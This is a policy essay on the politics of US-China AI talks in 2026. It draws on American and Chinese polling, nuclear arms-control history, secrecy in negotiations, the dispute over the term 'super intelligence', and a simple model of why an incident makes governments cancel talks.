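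*As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey on relations with China in general. In July, 57 per cent of Americans preferred friendly cooperation and engagement, while 40 per cent preferred to limit the growth of China's power. On a scale where 100 means very warm feelings, Americans gave China an average of 39, up from 26 in 2024. Trump's most committed supporters have not followed him towards engagement. Among Republicans who identify with his Make America Great Again movement, 63 per cent wanted to limit China's power, while 57 per cent of other Republicans preferred engagement. Trump may be able to ignore his supporters' doubts because they trust him on other grounds, but a Republican successor might not be able to.

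Americans also want their country to be ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. Gallup had earlier found that 79 per cent thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* answered "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public considers AI a contest America must win. Much of the difference may come from how the pollsters counted the answers. Pew's questionnaire results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that another 34 per cent called leadership "somewhat important", which brings its total to 77 per cent.

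Thirty-six per cent of people told Pew that China was ahead in developing AI, while 12 per cent said the United States was. A third were not sure. Politicians who warn against losing the lead are therefore speaking to many people who think the United States has already lost it.

Many Americans want the United States both to lead in AI and to slow its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but respondents also wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. The United States cannot do both unless China slows down too, which gives a president a reason to talk to Beijing. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported on an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent said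 AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China.

### How the wording changes the answer

Caution is more attractive when it involves no tradeoff, so the most informative poll questions include one. Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, asked voters to choose between moving carefully to manage AI's risks and moving quickly to lead the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* contrasted a careful approach with staying ahead of countries like China. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented slower development as the tradeoff for safety standards and did not mention a rival.

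Two other pollsters asked people to consider actually falling behind. Change Research, a polling company, did so in April 2026, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes the poll. Politico did so in September, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes its main findings.

| Poll | Date and sample | What respondents had to weigh | Result |
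|---|---|---|---|
| NTI and ReThink Media, from China Review News Agency | 10–14 September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Working with China to reduce AI risks, or winning the race as soon as possible | 85% for working with China |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% for, 9% against |
| Narrative Strategies | June 2026; 1,033 registered voters | Moving carefully to manage risks, or quickly to lead the world | 68% carefully, 25% quickly |
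| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, from Swartz | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, from Goddard | September 2026; US respondents | Slowing down to reduce the risk, and perhaps falling behind | Split |

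Sixty-three per cent of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. Change Research's earlier survey, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, found clearer support for strict rules, which 62 per cent wanted even if they slowed innovation. In the same survey, 65 per cent supported trying to preserve America's lead over China.

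Comparing polls can't isolate the effect of wording, because each pollster reached different people at a different time. Asking the same people twice is a better test, and America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, did this in 2024. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 per cent preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, 14 points more than when they first heard the question. Half still preferred limits. An argument about China can therefore change the minds of perhaps one person in seven, which is enough to decide a close vote but not to reverse the large majorities in most of the polls above.

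Cooperation can look less popular when a survey question offers no alternative, even if the partners are allies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports that 55 per cent of likely voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 per cent opposed it. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in online panels. Support was 30 points lower than NTI found for working with China, although allies should be the easier partners. The institute's margin of error was 4.2 points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. NTI's respondents were choosing between cooperation and a race, while the institute's respondents could reject coordination without choosing anything else. Across eight questions in the institute's survey, support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

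The polls on slowing down also leave out what China would do in return. Respondents who hear that America might slow down and fall behind will probably imagine China speeding ahead, while those who hear about working with China may imagine both countries slowing down and neither falling behind. The same people could therefore have produced both the 85 per cent support for cooperation and the divided answer to Politico. But a government that negotiated would have to persuade them that China would keep to the agreement, which few of these questions required them to consider.

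University of Maryland researchers came closer to testing this by giving respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. One objection was that a country that gave up such weapons could give its enemies an advantage. After hearing both sides, 74 per cent of respondents, including 75 per cent of Republicans, still favoured working for a treaty with an international agency to enforce it. Overall support was down from 81 per cent in 2024. The enforcement agency may have reassured respondents, and the current AI talks have nothing like it.

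### A few determined opponents

Polls measure how many people hold an opinion, but legislators also care how many would change their vote because of it. Imagine a congressional district where 80,000 voters favour AI talks with China and 15,000 oppose them. If one supporter in a hundred and one opponent in ten would change their vote over the issue, a representative who supports talks would gain 800 votes and lose 1,500. The representative would lose 700 votes overall, even though supporters of talks outnumber opponents by more than five to one.

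The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is plausible. Someone who sees every meeting with Beijing as appeasement knows which politician to blame, while the people an incident line would protect have little reason to base their vote on it. Friedman also found that American voters associate hawkishness with strong leadership, which opponents of talks can use.

Supporters could become more determined. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue. According to the Los Angeles Times, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of the subject. A candidate could win votes by taking up AI safety, but that candidate might promise only domestic rules and never mention talks with China.

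### Congress and the midterm elections

On 18 September 2026, two days before Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for sustained talks with China on AI safety. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the group with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. The signatories wanted shared standards and red lines, and a standing crisis channel that would also carry reports of anomalous events (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*). They also asked the governments to address the spread of advanced AI to third parties and bring together researchers from the two countries.

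A week later the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The letter probably did not lead to either, because Reuters had reported in July that the governments were planning a dialogue. Its value to the administration was political, because the signatories had asked for these talks in writing and would find it awkward to attack Trump for holding them. But no Republican signed, and neither did the legislators most likely to call the talks a concession.

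On 23 September, while Xi was visiting the United States, Democratic Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to demand votes on bills restricting China's access to advanced chips. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quoted Schumer saying Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". A White House spokesperson replied that Democrats had stood by while critical technology left the country under Biden.

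Schumer was objecting to chip sales, and a legislator can consistently oppose those sales while supporting an incident channel. But Bessent and He Lifeng handle AI and trade together. If China asked for looser chip controls in return for a better incident channel, Democrats who had supported the channel might vote against the package. Warren wanted Congress to set chip policy by law rather than leave it to negotiations with Beijing. That would protect the AI talks from the suspicion that Trump was trading chips for them, but it would also leave Bessent with less to offer.

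Chip controls have much stronger political support than AI talks do. In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill to track the location of advanced chips, and Republicans agreed to put a similar Senate bill by Tom Cotton into the annual defence bill. A trade association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google urged Congress to keep Cotton's measure out. Companies affected by chip controls pay lobbyists to fight them because they can calculate what a bill would cost, while nobody stands to make much money from an incident line.

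The midterm elections of 3 November strengthened the Democrats. Two days later Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, Nextgov). Nextgov also quoted Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who used his victory speech to mock technology executives for warning of human extinction while digging bunkers for themselves. Both treated dangerous AI as a problem for ordinary politics, but only Walkinshaw connected it with China. The next Congress will probably contain more members who favour AI diplomacy and more who want strict chip controls, with many members supporting both.

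### What is known about Chinese opinion

Surveys in China offer much less help. China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that the share of Chinese respondents who saw the United States as a threat to China's national security rose from 61 per cent in July and August 2025 to 73 per cent between October and January. Even so, China Pulse found public support for Beijing engaging directly with Washington on the most stressful issues between them. Respondents ranked cultural exchange and education lower, although governments usually consider these safer subjects for cooperation. That is encouraging for talks on hard subjects, but respondents who want engagement on stressful issues may be thinking of tariffs or Taiwan rather than AI.

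In 2024, the polling company Ipsos found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Respondents were judging consumer products, and a person can enjoy a translation app and still fear that a powerful model will escape control. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population, so it misses many of the people with the least experience of the technology.

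State control of the news in China limits what any survey on catastrophic risk can show. If official media present AI mainly as a source of national strength, respondents may have heard few arguments for worrying about it, and some will hesitate to tell a stranger that they disagree with government policy. Chinese citizens who want talks cannot vote for leaders who support them and have little freedom to organise a campaign. Xi can therefore start talks without public demand, and he faces few consequences at home if he lets them lapse.

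### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Americans who campaigned against nuclear testing in the 1950s had elections and the freedom to organise. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell on inhabitants of the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died later that year. Nuclear weapons were now harming people in peacetime. Scientists also found milk contaminated with strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bone as it does calcium. From 1958 researchers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure how much of it children had absorbed.

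The campaign drew on scientists as well as parents. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In the United States, activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). A 1957 Gallup poll found that 63 per cent of Americans supported stopping tests if every other nation, including the Soviet Union, did the same. The recent polls on slowing down AI did not include the condition that rivals do so too.

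In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests when negotiations with the Soviet Union and Britain opened that autumn. In *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, based on decades of research in government and peace group archives, the historian Lawrence Wittner credited the protests with much of this change. Wittner found that Eisenhower had told officials that world opinion could be more powerful than hydrogen bombs in forcing American policy. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reached a similar judgement in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), which focused more on why presidents enter talks than on what the talks produce. He argued that protest can make a president fear voters, strengthen members of Congress who want talks, and supply ideas to officials who already favour them.

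Eisenhower had other reasons for suspending nuclear tests. Moscow had announced its own suspension in March 1958, so American testing made Washington look like the obstacle to peace. Over the summer, Western and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva had concluded that a monitoring system could detect most tests. These reasons don't rule out the influence of protest. The Soviet announcement embarrassed Washington because people in many countries feared fallout, and the scientists met because leaders were under pressure to find out whether a ban could work.

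Public pressure is a weaker explanation for the treaty that President John F. Kennedy concluded in 1963. The suspension of tests had collapsed in 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had since frightened both governments. Kennedy also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Protest could explain that exception, because underground tests release far less fallout. Difficulties with verification could explain it equally well, because the governments could not agree on how many inspections a full ban would need, and each could detect atmospheric tests without inspecting the other's territory.

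Activists had a clearer effect on ratification. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and founder of SANE who had carried messages between Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, recalled that letters to Congress that summer ran about fifteen to one against a test ban. Few supporters were writing. Cousins helped organise a citizens' committee that bought advertisements and recruited business leaders, clergy and scientists to speak for the treaty. By September, polls showed about four-fifths of the public in favour, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy had also promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Once the fallout stopped, many people who had marched against it lost interest in the weapons.

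### The nuclear freeze

The next major campaign, for a nuclear freeze, asked for much more. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, each on condition that the other did the same. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 planning a large military build-up and was in no hurry to negotiate on long-range weapons. On 12 June 1982 the freeze movement drew about a million people to a demonstration in New York. That year, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

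Reagan's policy changed while the movement was growing. He proposed cuts in long-range missiles in May 1982, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks opened in Geneva at the end of June. Knopf counted this among the cases in which protest led a president to negotiate sooner than he had intended. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, would have had reason to play down the protesters' influence, but he told Wittner that the administration had taken the freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programmes in Congress and to Reagan's re-election.

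Opening talks is a much smaller concession than accepting a freeze, and Reagan never accepted a freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weaker one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Some members evidently wanted to satisfy the campaigners without stopping the weapons. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, although polls had regularly put public support for one at about 70 per cent. That support dropped sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might keep an advantage or cheat without detection.

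Protest in Western Europe had a delayed effect. In the autumn of 1981, hundreds of thousands of people marched there against NATO's plan to station new American medium-range missiles in the region. In November Reagan offered to cancel the missiles if Moscow dismantled all of its own. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse, which it did. Soviet negotiators walked out at the end of 1983, when the new missiles began to arrive, and American protests did not bring them back. But after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, he moved towards the American position, and in 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating the whole class of missiles. Reagan would have found it hard to refuse once Moscow agreed, because he had proposed the idea in public.

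Other historians give more credit to the leaders. Reagan was horrified by the prospect of nuclear war, and he learned late in 1983 that Soviet officials might have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and was willing to accept inspections his predecessors had refused. Reagan's admirers argue that the build-up itself forced Moscow to bargain. These explanations fit the treaty of 1987 better than protest does, because the freeze movement had lost most of its strength by then. They don't explain as well why Reagan began talks in 1982, before the war scare and almost three years before Gorbachev took office. Public pressure probably affected when talks opened much more than whether they reached agreement.

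### The AI employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They resemble Pauling's scientists more than the crowds of 1982, because they have expert knowledge but too few votes to worry a president. Unlike most of Pauling's signatories, those who build frontier models can also put pressure on their employers by resigning or refusing to work on a project, because the best of them would be hard to replace. That pressure affects governments only if executives or legislators take up the cause.

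Legislators responded to warnings from inside the industry. In their September letter, Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI who had warned the previous week that AI without guardrails could endanger humanity. The Los Angeles Times reported that company leaders were also calling for a slowdown. But the employees do not deserve credit for the US-China dialogue, because Trump and Xi had already discussed a new relationship in Beijing in May, and the plan for AI talks became public in the same month as the letter.

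The test-ban campaigners could show parents measurements of what was in their children's milk. AI employees mostly warn about harms that have not yet happened, and their evidence often comes from tests that outsiders cannot repeat. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent of Americans were already very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but the employees still need to answer Trump's objection that China would gain if American companies slowed down. Forsberg faced the same objection about the Soviet Union and answered it by asking both governments to stop together. AI employees who want a slower pace could do the same, but only if the American and Chinese governments are talking.

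## Secrecy, leaks and public statements

Campaigners can push governments into talks, but negotiators prefer to bargain in private. When Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York in September 2026, neither government published a transcript or a list of proposals. Political scientists have given several reasons why negotiators prefer privacy.

### What privacy gives negotiators

Private sessions let the two sides test many proposals without having to defend the ones that fail. For example, an American negotiator might want to know whether China would report accidents at its AI laboratories if the United States reported its own for a year first. In private, she can ask this and drop the idea if the answer is no. If she said it in public, it would become an American offer, which senators would attack the same evening and the Chinese side would treat as the starting point for the next round.

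Privacy also removes the reward for posturing. David Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, modelled bargaining by representatives whose constituents are unsure whether to trust them. If constituents are watching, a representative can prove his loyalty by making tough demands, even when those demands put a good agreement at risk.

In an invented example, a deal is worth 10 points to a negotiator. A reasonable demand leads to a deal nine times in ten, so it is worth 9 points on average, while an extreme demand leads to one six times in ten and is worth 6. If voters see him make the extreme demand and reward him with 4 points of extra approval, it is worth 10, and he makes it. Behind closed doors, voters see only the result, so he loses the 4 points and does better with the reasonable demand. Stasavage did not conclude that talks should always be closed, however, because constituents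 who cannot watch them cannot tell when their representative has given too much away.

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Shuhei Kurizaki (2007) models how a private threat can work just as well as a public one, with less danger of an unnecessary war. A public threat is more believable because of the audience cost of backing down, but publicity also makes it humiliating for the other side to give in. A private threat is less believable but easier to obey. If Washington privately warned Beijing that it would cut off a Chinese company's chips unless the company withdrew a dangerous model, Beijing could order the withdrawal as ordinary regulation and never mention the warning.

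Friendly messages raise a different problem, because a promise made in secret seems to carry little risk for the sender. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) argued in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* that it can carry serious risk, since the rival may reveal it. A leader who would suffer badly at home from exposure therefore shows that he is serious by making the approach. This fits poorly with Kurizaki's argument that secrecy helps because nobody finds out. A channel that could never leak would fully protect a leader who backed down, but an offer made through it would prove little about the sender's sincerity.

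Secrecy also has drawbacks. A small circle of envoys usually excludes specialists who would have caught mistakes. When the secret comes out, people wonder what else they have not been told. Legislators who had no part in a deal have little reason to defend it.

### The leak of July 1971

A back channel is a secret line of communication between trusted envoys that runs beside or in place of official talks. From early 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, used one with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened later that year, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. They soon stalled because Moscow wanted to begin with a treaty on missile defences, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles too.

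Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise that combined a treaty on missile defences with a temporary freeze on some offensive missiles. The governments announced it on 20 May 1971. Smith, who was officially conducting the negotiations, learned of it the day before.

On 23 July *The New York Times* published a report by William Beecher that disclosed the American negotiating position, including the fallback, which is what a delegation may accept if the other side rejects its first proposal. Soviet negotiators could now refuse the first proposal and wait for the second. Nixon was furious and wanted officials to take lie-detector tests.

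The talks went on, and in May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both agreements in Moscow. Beecher had exposed a position that the two governments could still change, and Kissinger and Dobrynin could still negotiate privately. Their main bargain had been public since May 1971, so the leak did not reveal a betrayal. The talks probably survived mainly because both leaders wanted a summit. A week before the leak, Nixon had announced that he would visit China, which gave Moscow a strong motive to improve its own relations with Washington. The same leak could have done far more damage if neither side had much wanted the talks.

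Leaving out the experts did more lasting harm. Kissinger had not made clear to Dobrynin whether the freeze would cover submarine-launched missiles, and American negotiators spent much of the following year trying to get them included. The Senate approved the treaty on defences by 88 votes to 2. But Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who thought the freeze favoured Moscow, attached a condition to the approval of the freeze, asking that no future treaty leave the United States with inferior forces.

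### The Oman channel

In July 2012 two American officials flew secretly to Muscat, the capital of Oman, to meet Iranian diplomats. One was Jake Sullivan, later Biden's national security adviser. The first meeting achieved little, but in March 2013 William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there, and the Americans indicated that they might accept a small Iranian uranium enrichment programme under strict inspection. President Obama would have had great trouble raising this in public before he knew whether Iran would offer anything in return. Iran's supreme leader could have denied that any talks were taking place.

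The channel made faster progress after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013. On 24 November Iran signed an interim agreement in Geneva with the United States and five other powers. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and received limited sanctions relief.

News of the Oman meetings came out the same day. Earlier in November the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, had objected publicly to a draft that the Americans and Iranians had largely prepared without him. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the agreement a historic mistake. In December a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a bill threatening new sanctions. More than half the Senate co-sponsored it, but it never reached a vote. Congress later gave itself the right to review the final agreement, in a bill that passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1. Trump withdrew from that agreement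 in 2018.

Secrecy explains only part of this opposition. Many members of Congress objected to letting Iran enrich uranium at all, and they would have objected just as strongly to open negotiations, perhaps early enough to stop the talks. Secrecy got the two sides to a deal, but it left Obama without allies in Congress who had a stake in keeping that deal. He could have briefed a few senators in the autumn of 2013, once the Iranians were bargaining seriously, though each briefing would have made a leak more likely.

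### A joint cyber unit that lasted one day

Trump tried the reverse order on July 9, 2017. Two days after meeting Russian President Vladimir Putin in Hamburg, he wrote on Twitter that they had discussed forming "an impenetrable Cyber Security unit" to guard against election hacking. American intelligence agencies had concluded six months earlier that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. Senator Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, compared the plan to setting up a chemical weapons unit with Syrian President Bashar al-Assad, who had used such weapons. That evening Trump wrote that discussing the unit did not mean it could happen.

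The governments had not published a draft, named any staff or described what each would tell the other. Critics could therefore assume that American experts would be explaining their defences to the people who had broken through them, and Trump's officials had no text to disprove it. Private preparation might not have rescued the idea, because the proposed partner was also suspected of the break-ins, but it would at least have shown officials how weak the idea was before Trump publicly backed it.

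The White House announced a US-China channel for AI incidents in September 2026. It was hardly more detailed than the 2017 plan but drew far less ridicule. Bessent and He Lifeng had worked on it beforehand, and it protects both countries against accidents and criminals as well as against each other.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its text on Xi's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11.29 pm in Washington on 25 September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published the Chinese list of outcomes, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a little over four hours later, so Chinese officials had time to read the American version first. Xinhua's English version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), followed that evening, Beijing time. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree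 to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American sentences on AI, so they can be compared line by line with the Chinese list.

| | White House | Xinhua, English | Xinhua, Chinese (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two sides agree to establish it |
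| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | The next "exchange", by November 2026 | The next "exchange", in November 2026 | The next "dialogue", in November this year |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
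| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing | Nothing |

The two English versions match so closely that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft and each side used its own term for the technology. Both refer to a "next" meeting because the first had taken place in New York.

The Chinese-language list has "dialogue" instead of "exchange", a small difference that could matter later. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November. "Exchange" allows that reading, but "dialogue" hardly does. If the officials' round due on 27 November did not take place, the White House could argue that the presidents had already kept the promise by meeting on the 19th. Beijing would find that argument harder to explain to Chinese readers.

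The claim about terminology appears only on the American side. Mint reported that Trump had written on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. The Chinese reply, Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), appeared in English eleven minutes after the English list. In it, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, and that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed. This wording suggests that Xi had not already agreed to the term.

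Even this careful answer changed as it was reported. In the Chinese original, carried by the Hong Kong China News Agency, the ministry took the American position seriously. In NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a syndicated report, Beijing "valued" Washington's use of the term, which sounds like approval. Xi had made no public comment on the name, and his interpreters kept using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

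The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) pointed out that after the Beijing summit in May, the White House adopted Xi's description of the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the two governments defined strategic stability differently. It also noted that the White House listed rare earths, the metals whose export China restricts, among the summit's outcomes, while the main Chinese readout did not name them.

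### Does the ambiguity help?

For now, using two names does little harm and some good. Trump can tell Americans that he won an argument, and the Chinese ministry avoided contradicting him a day after a state visit. Neither government had to concede anything about risks or duties. The two terms also cover the same technology, because an executive order Trump signed on 29 September gives "super intelligence" the meaning American law already gives to "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

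That may change, because the same order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which might be broader or narrower than the old one. The deadline is 28 November, a day after the reported date of the next round of the dialogue. Only Congress can change the law, and it may do nothing. If it adopted a narrower definition, covering only the most powerful systems, Americans could decide that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident", while Beijing still expected a warning about it. Philosophers have also used "superintelligence" since the 1990s to mean machines far cleverer than any human, which adds to the confusion. Under that meaning, the channel promised in the American text would cover only accidents involving machines that do not exist.

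The order also makes joint documents harder to write. Under it, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the term artificial intelligence, and Arnold & Porter report that on 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered people who used the old term "THE ENEMY". On 23 September, the day Xi's visit began, the State Department had told diplomats who deal with international organisations to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead (ABC News, *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*, 2026). In October it extended the rule to speeches, emails and job titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, 2026). An American diplomat who accepts "AI" in a joint text now takes a risk at home, and accepting "SI" would require a Chinese diplomat to make a concession his ministry declined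 to make in September.

When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text of their communiqué had Washington "acknowledge" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text used a verb that usually means "recognise". The difference let both leaders sign, and the relationship has survived for more than four decades, though officials still argue about the wording. A difference over the name of a technology should be easier to handle than one over who owns an island. Each government could keep its own term in its own version and attach a shared definition to both. Specialists have already done some of this work in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which has held 14 rounds and produced three reports on AI terminology, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

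The ambiguity over military AI is more dangerous because it concerns what each side has promised to do. Bessent has worded the Shenzhen understanding in several ways, and Beijing has confirmed none of them. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), for example, he says that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If a Chinese drone selects its own target, Americans may accuse Beijing of breaking a promise it never published.

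Leaders also create trouble when they speak for the other side. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi then publicly called for both countries to keep AI under human control, which is at least a different emphasis. Kratsios did better by speaking only for his own government. He supported the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). He reassured American opponents of regulation without telling them what China had accepted.

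### What governments can safely publish

A government risks little by publishing a fact that the other government already knows and that reveals nothing about what either side would accept. The American readout of the Geneva round, preserved by The American Presidency Project (2024), contains several such facts. The White House gave the date, city and subject, named both heads of its delegation, and listed the agencies on each side. China had sent officials from its ministries of science and industry, its internet regulator and its economic planning commission, along with its diplomats. The list showed outsiders that people who regulate AI had attended, which nobody can say with confidence about the New York meeting of 2026.

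Governments that withhold the date and delegation of talks rarely keep them secret. On 19 May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date or delegation. In July, sources told Reuters that the talks would take place in September and that Bessent would lead the US delegation. The White House and the Treasury did not answer questions about the report, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The talks went ahead on schedule, so the leak did them no visible harm, but it left Chinese commentators free to say that Washington had asked for the meeting out of fear. A short joint announcement could have presented the meeting as the presidents' shared decision.

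Governments need to take more care when disclosing topics than when disclosing names. Opponents learn little from a topic like "testing models before release", but "whether to share American tests for biological weapons risks" reveals a possible concession. If governments announce an exact date in advance, a harmless postponement looks like a breakdown. They can avoid this by announcing only the month beforehand and giving the day afterwards.

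Negotiators should keep fallback positions and exploratory offers private while bargaining continues, along with technical details that would help someone attack or misuse a model. Alerts about particular incidents need their own publicity rules. Final commitments should be public, because a promise that binds a government will have to survive its legislature and its next president, and the Oman channel suggests that people who learn of a deal late are slow to defend it. If Bessent's understanding on military decisions is meant to last, both governments will eventually have to publish it in the same words.

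They could start with the round planned for 27 November. Both governments already know whether it took place and who led each side, and publishing those facts would not reveal either side's position.

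## How public outrage after an incident breaks off talks

Governments rarely choose when an incident becomes public, even though they can decide what to publish about their talks. Suppose that a week before Bessent is due to meet He Lifeng, newspapers report that a Chinese AI system has shut down hospitals in Ohio. Nobody knows yet whether the cause was an attack, an accident or a criminal who had rented the system. Opponents of the talks go on television to demand a penalty and ask why a cabinet secretary still plans to meet the people they hold responsible.

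Most penalties are slow or hurt the country that imposes them. Tariffs raise prices for American buyers, and if Washington expels Chinese diplomats, Beijing will expel Americans. But cancelling a meeting needs no vote in Congress and costs voters nothing, and the administration can do it in an afternoon and reverse it later. So it cancels the meeting, even though the two governments might have used it to find out what had happened.

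### A simple model of the decision

Let V be the value of the meeting to a government, R the cost of restarting the talks later if it cancels now, and D the domestic cost of being seen at the meeting. The government keeps the meeting if

V + R > D

The difficulty of restarting talks, R, counts in favour of the meeting because a government that attends avoids it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose V is 2 and R is 1, so V + R is 3, and D is 8 on the day of the news and halves every month as public attention moves elsewhere. After one month D is 4, which is still above 3. After two months it is 2, and the meeting becomes possible again.

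That holds if the government has only postponed the meeting. If it has closed the channel, it must restart it before talking, so V must exceed D plus R. D would then have to fall below 1, which takes more than three months. The formula also suggests why junior officials can often keep talking. If so few people notice their meeting that D starts at only 2, the government never has a reason to cancel it.

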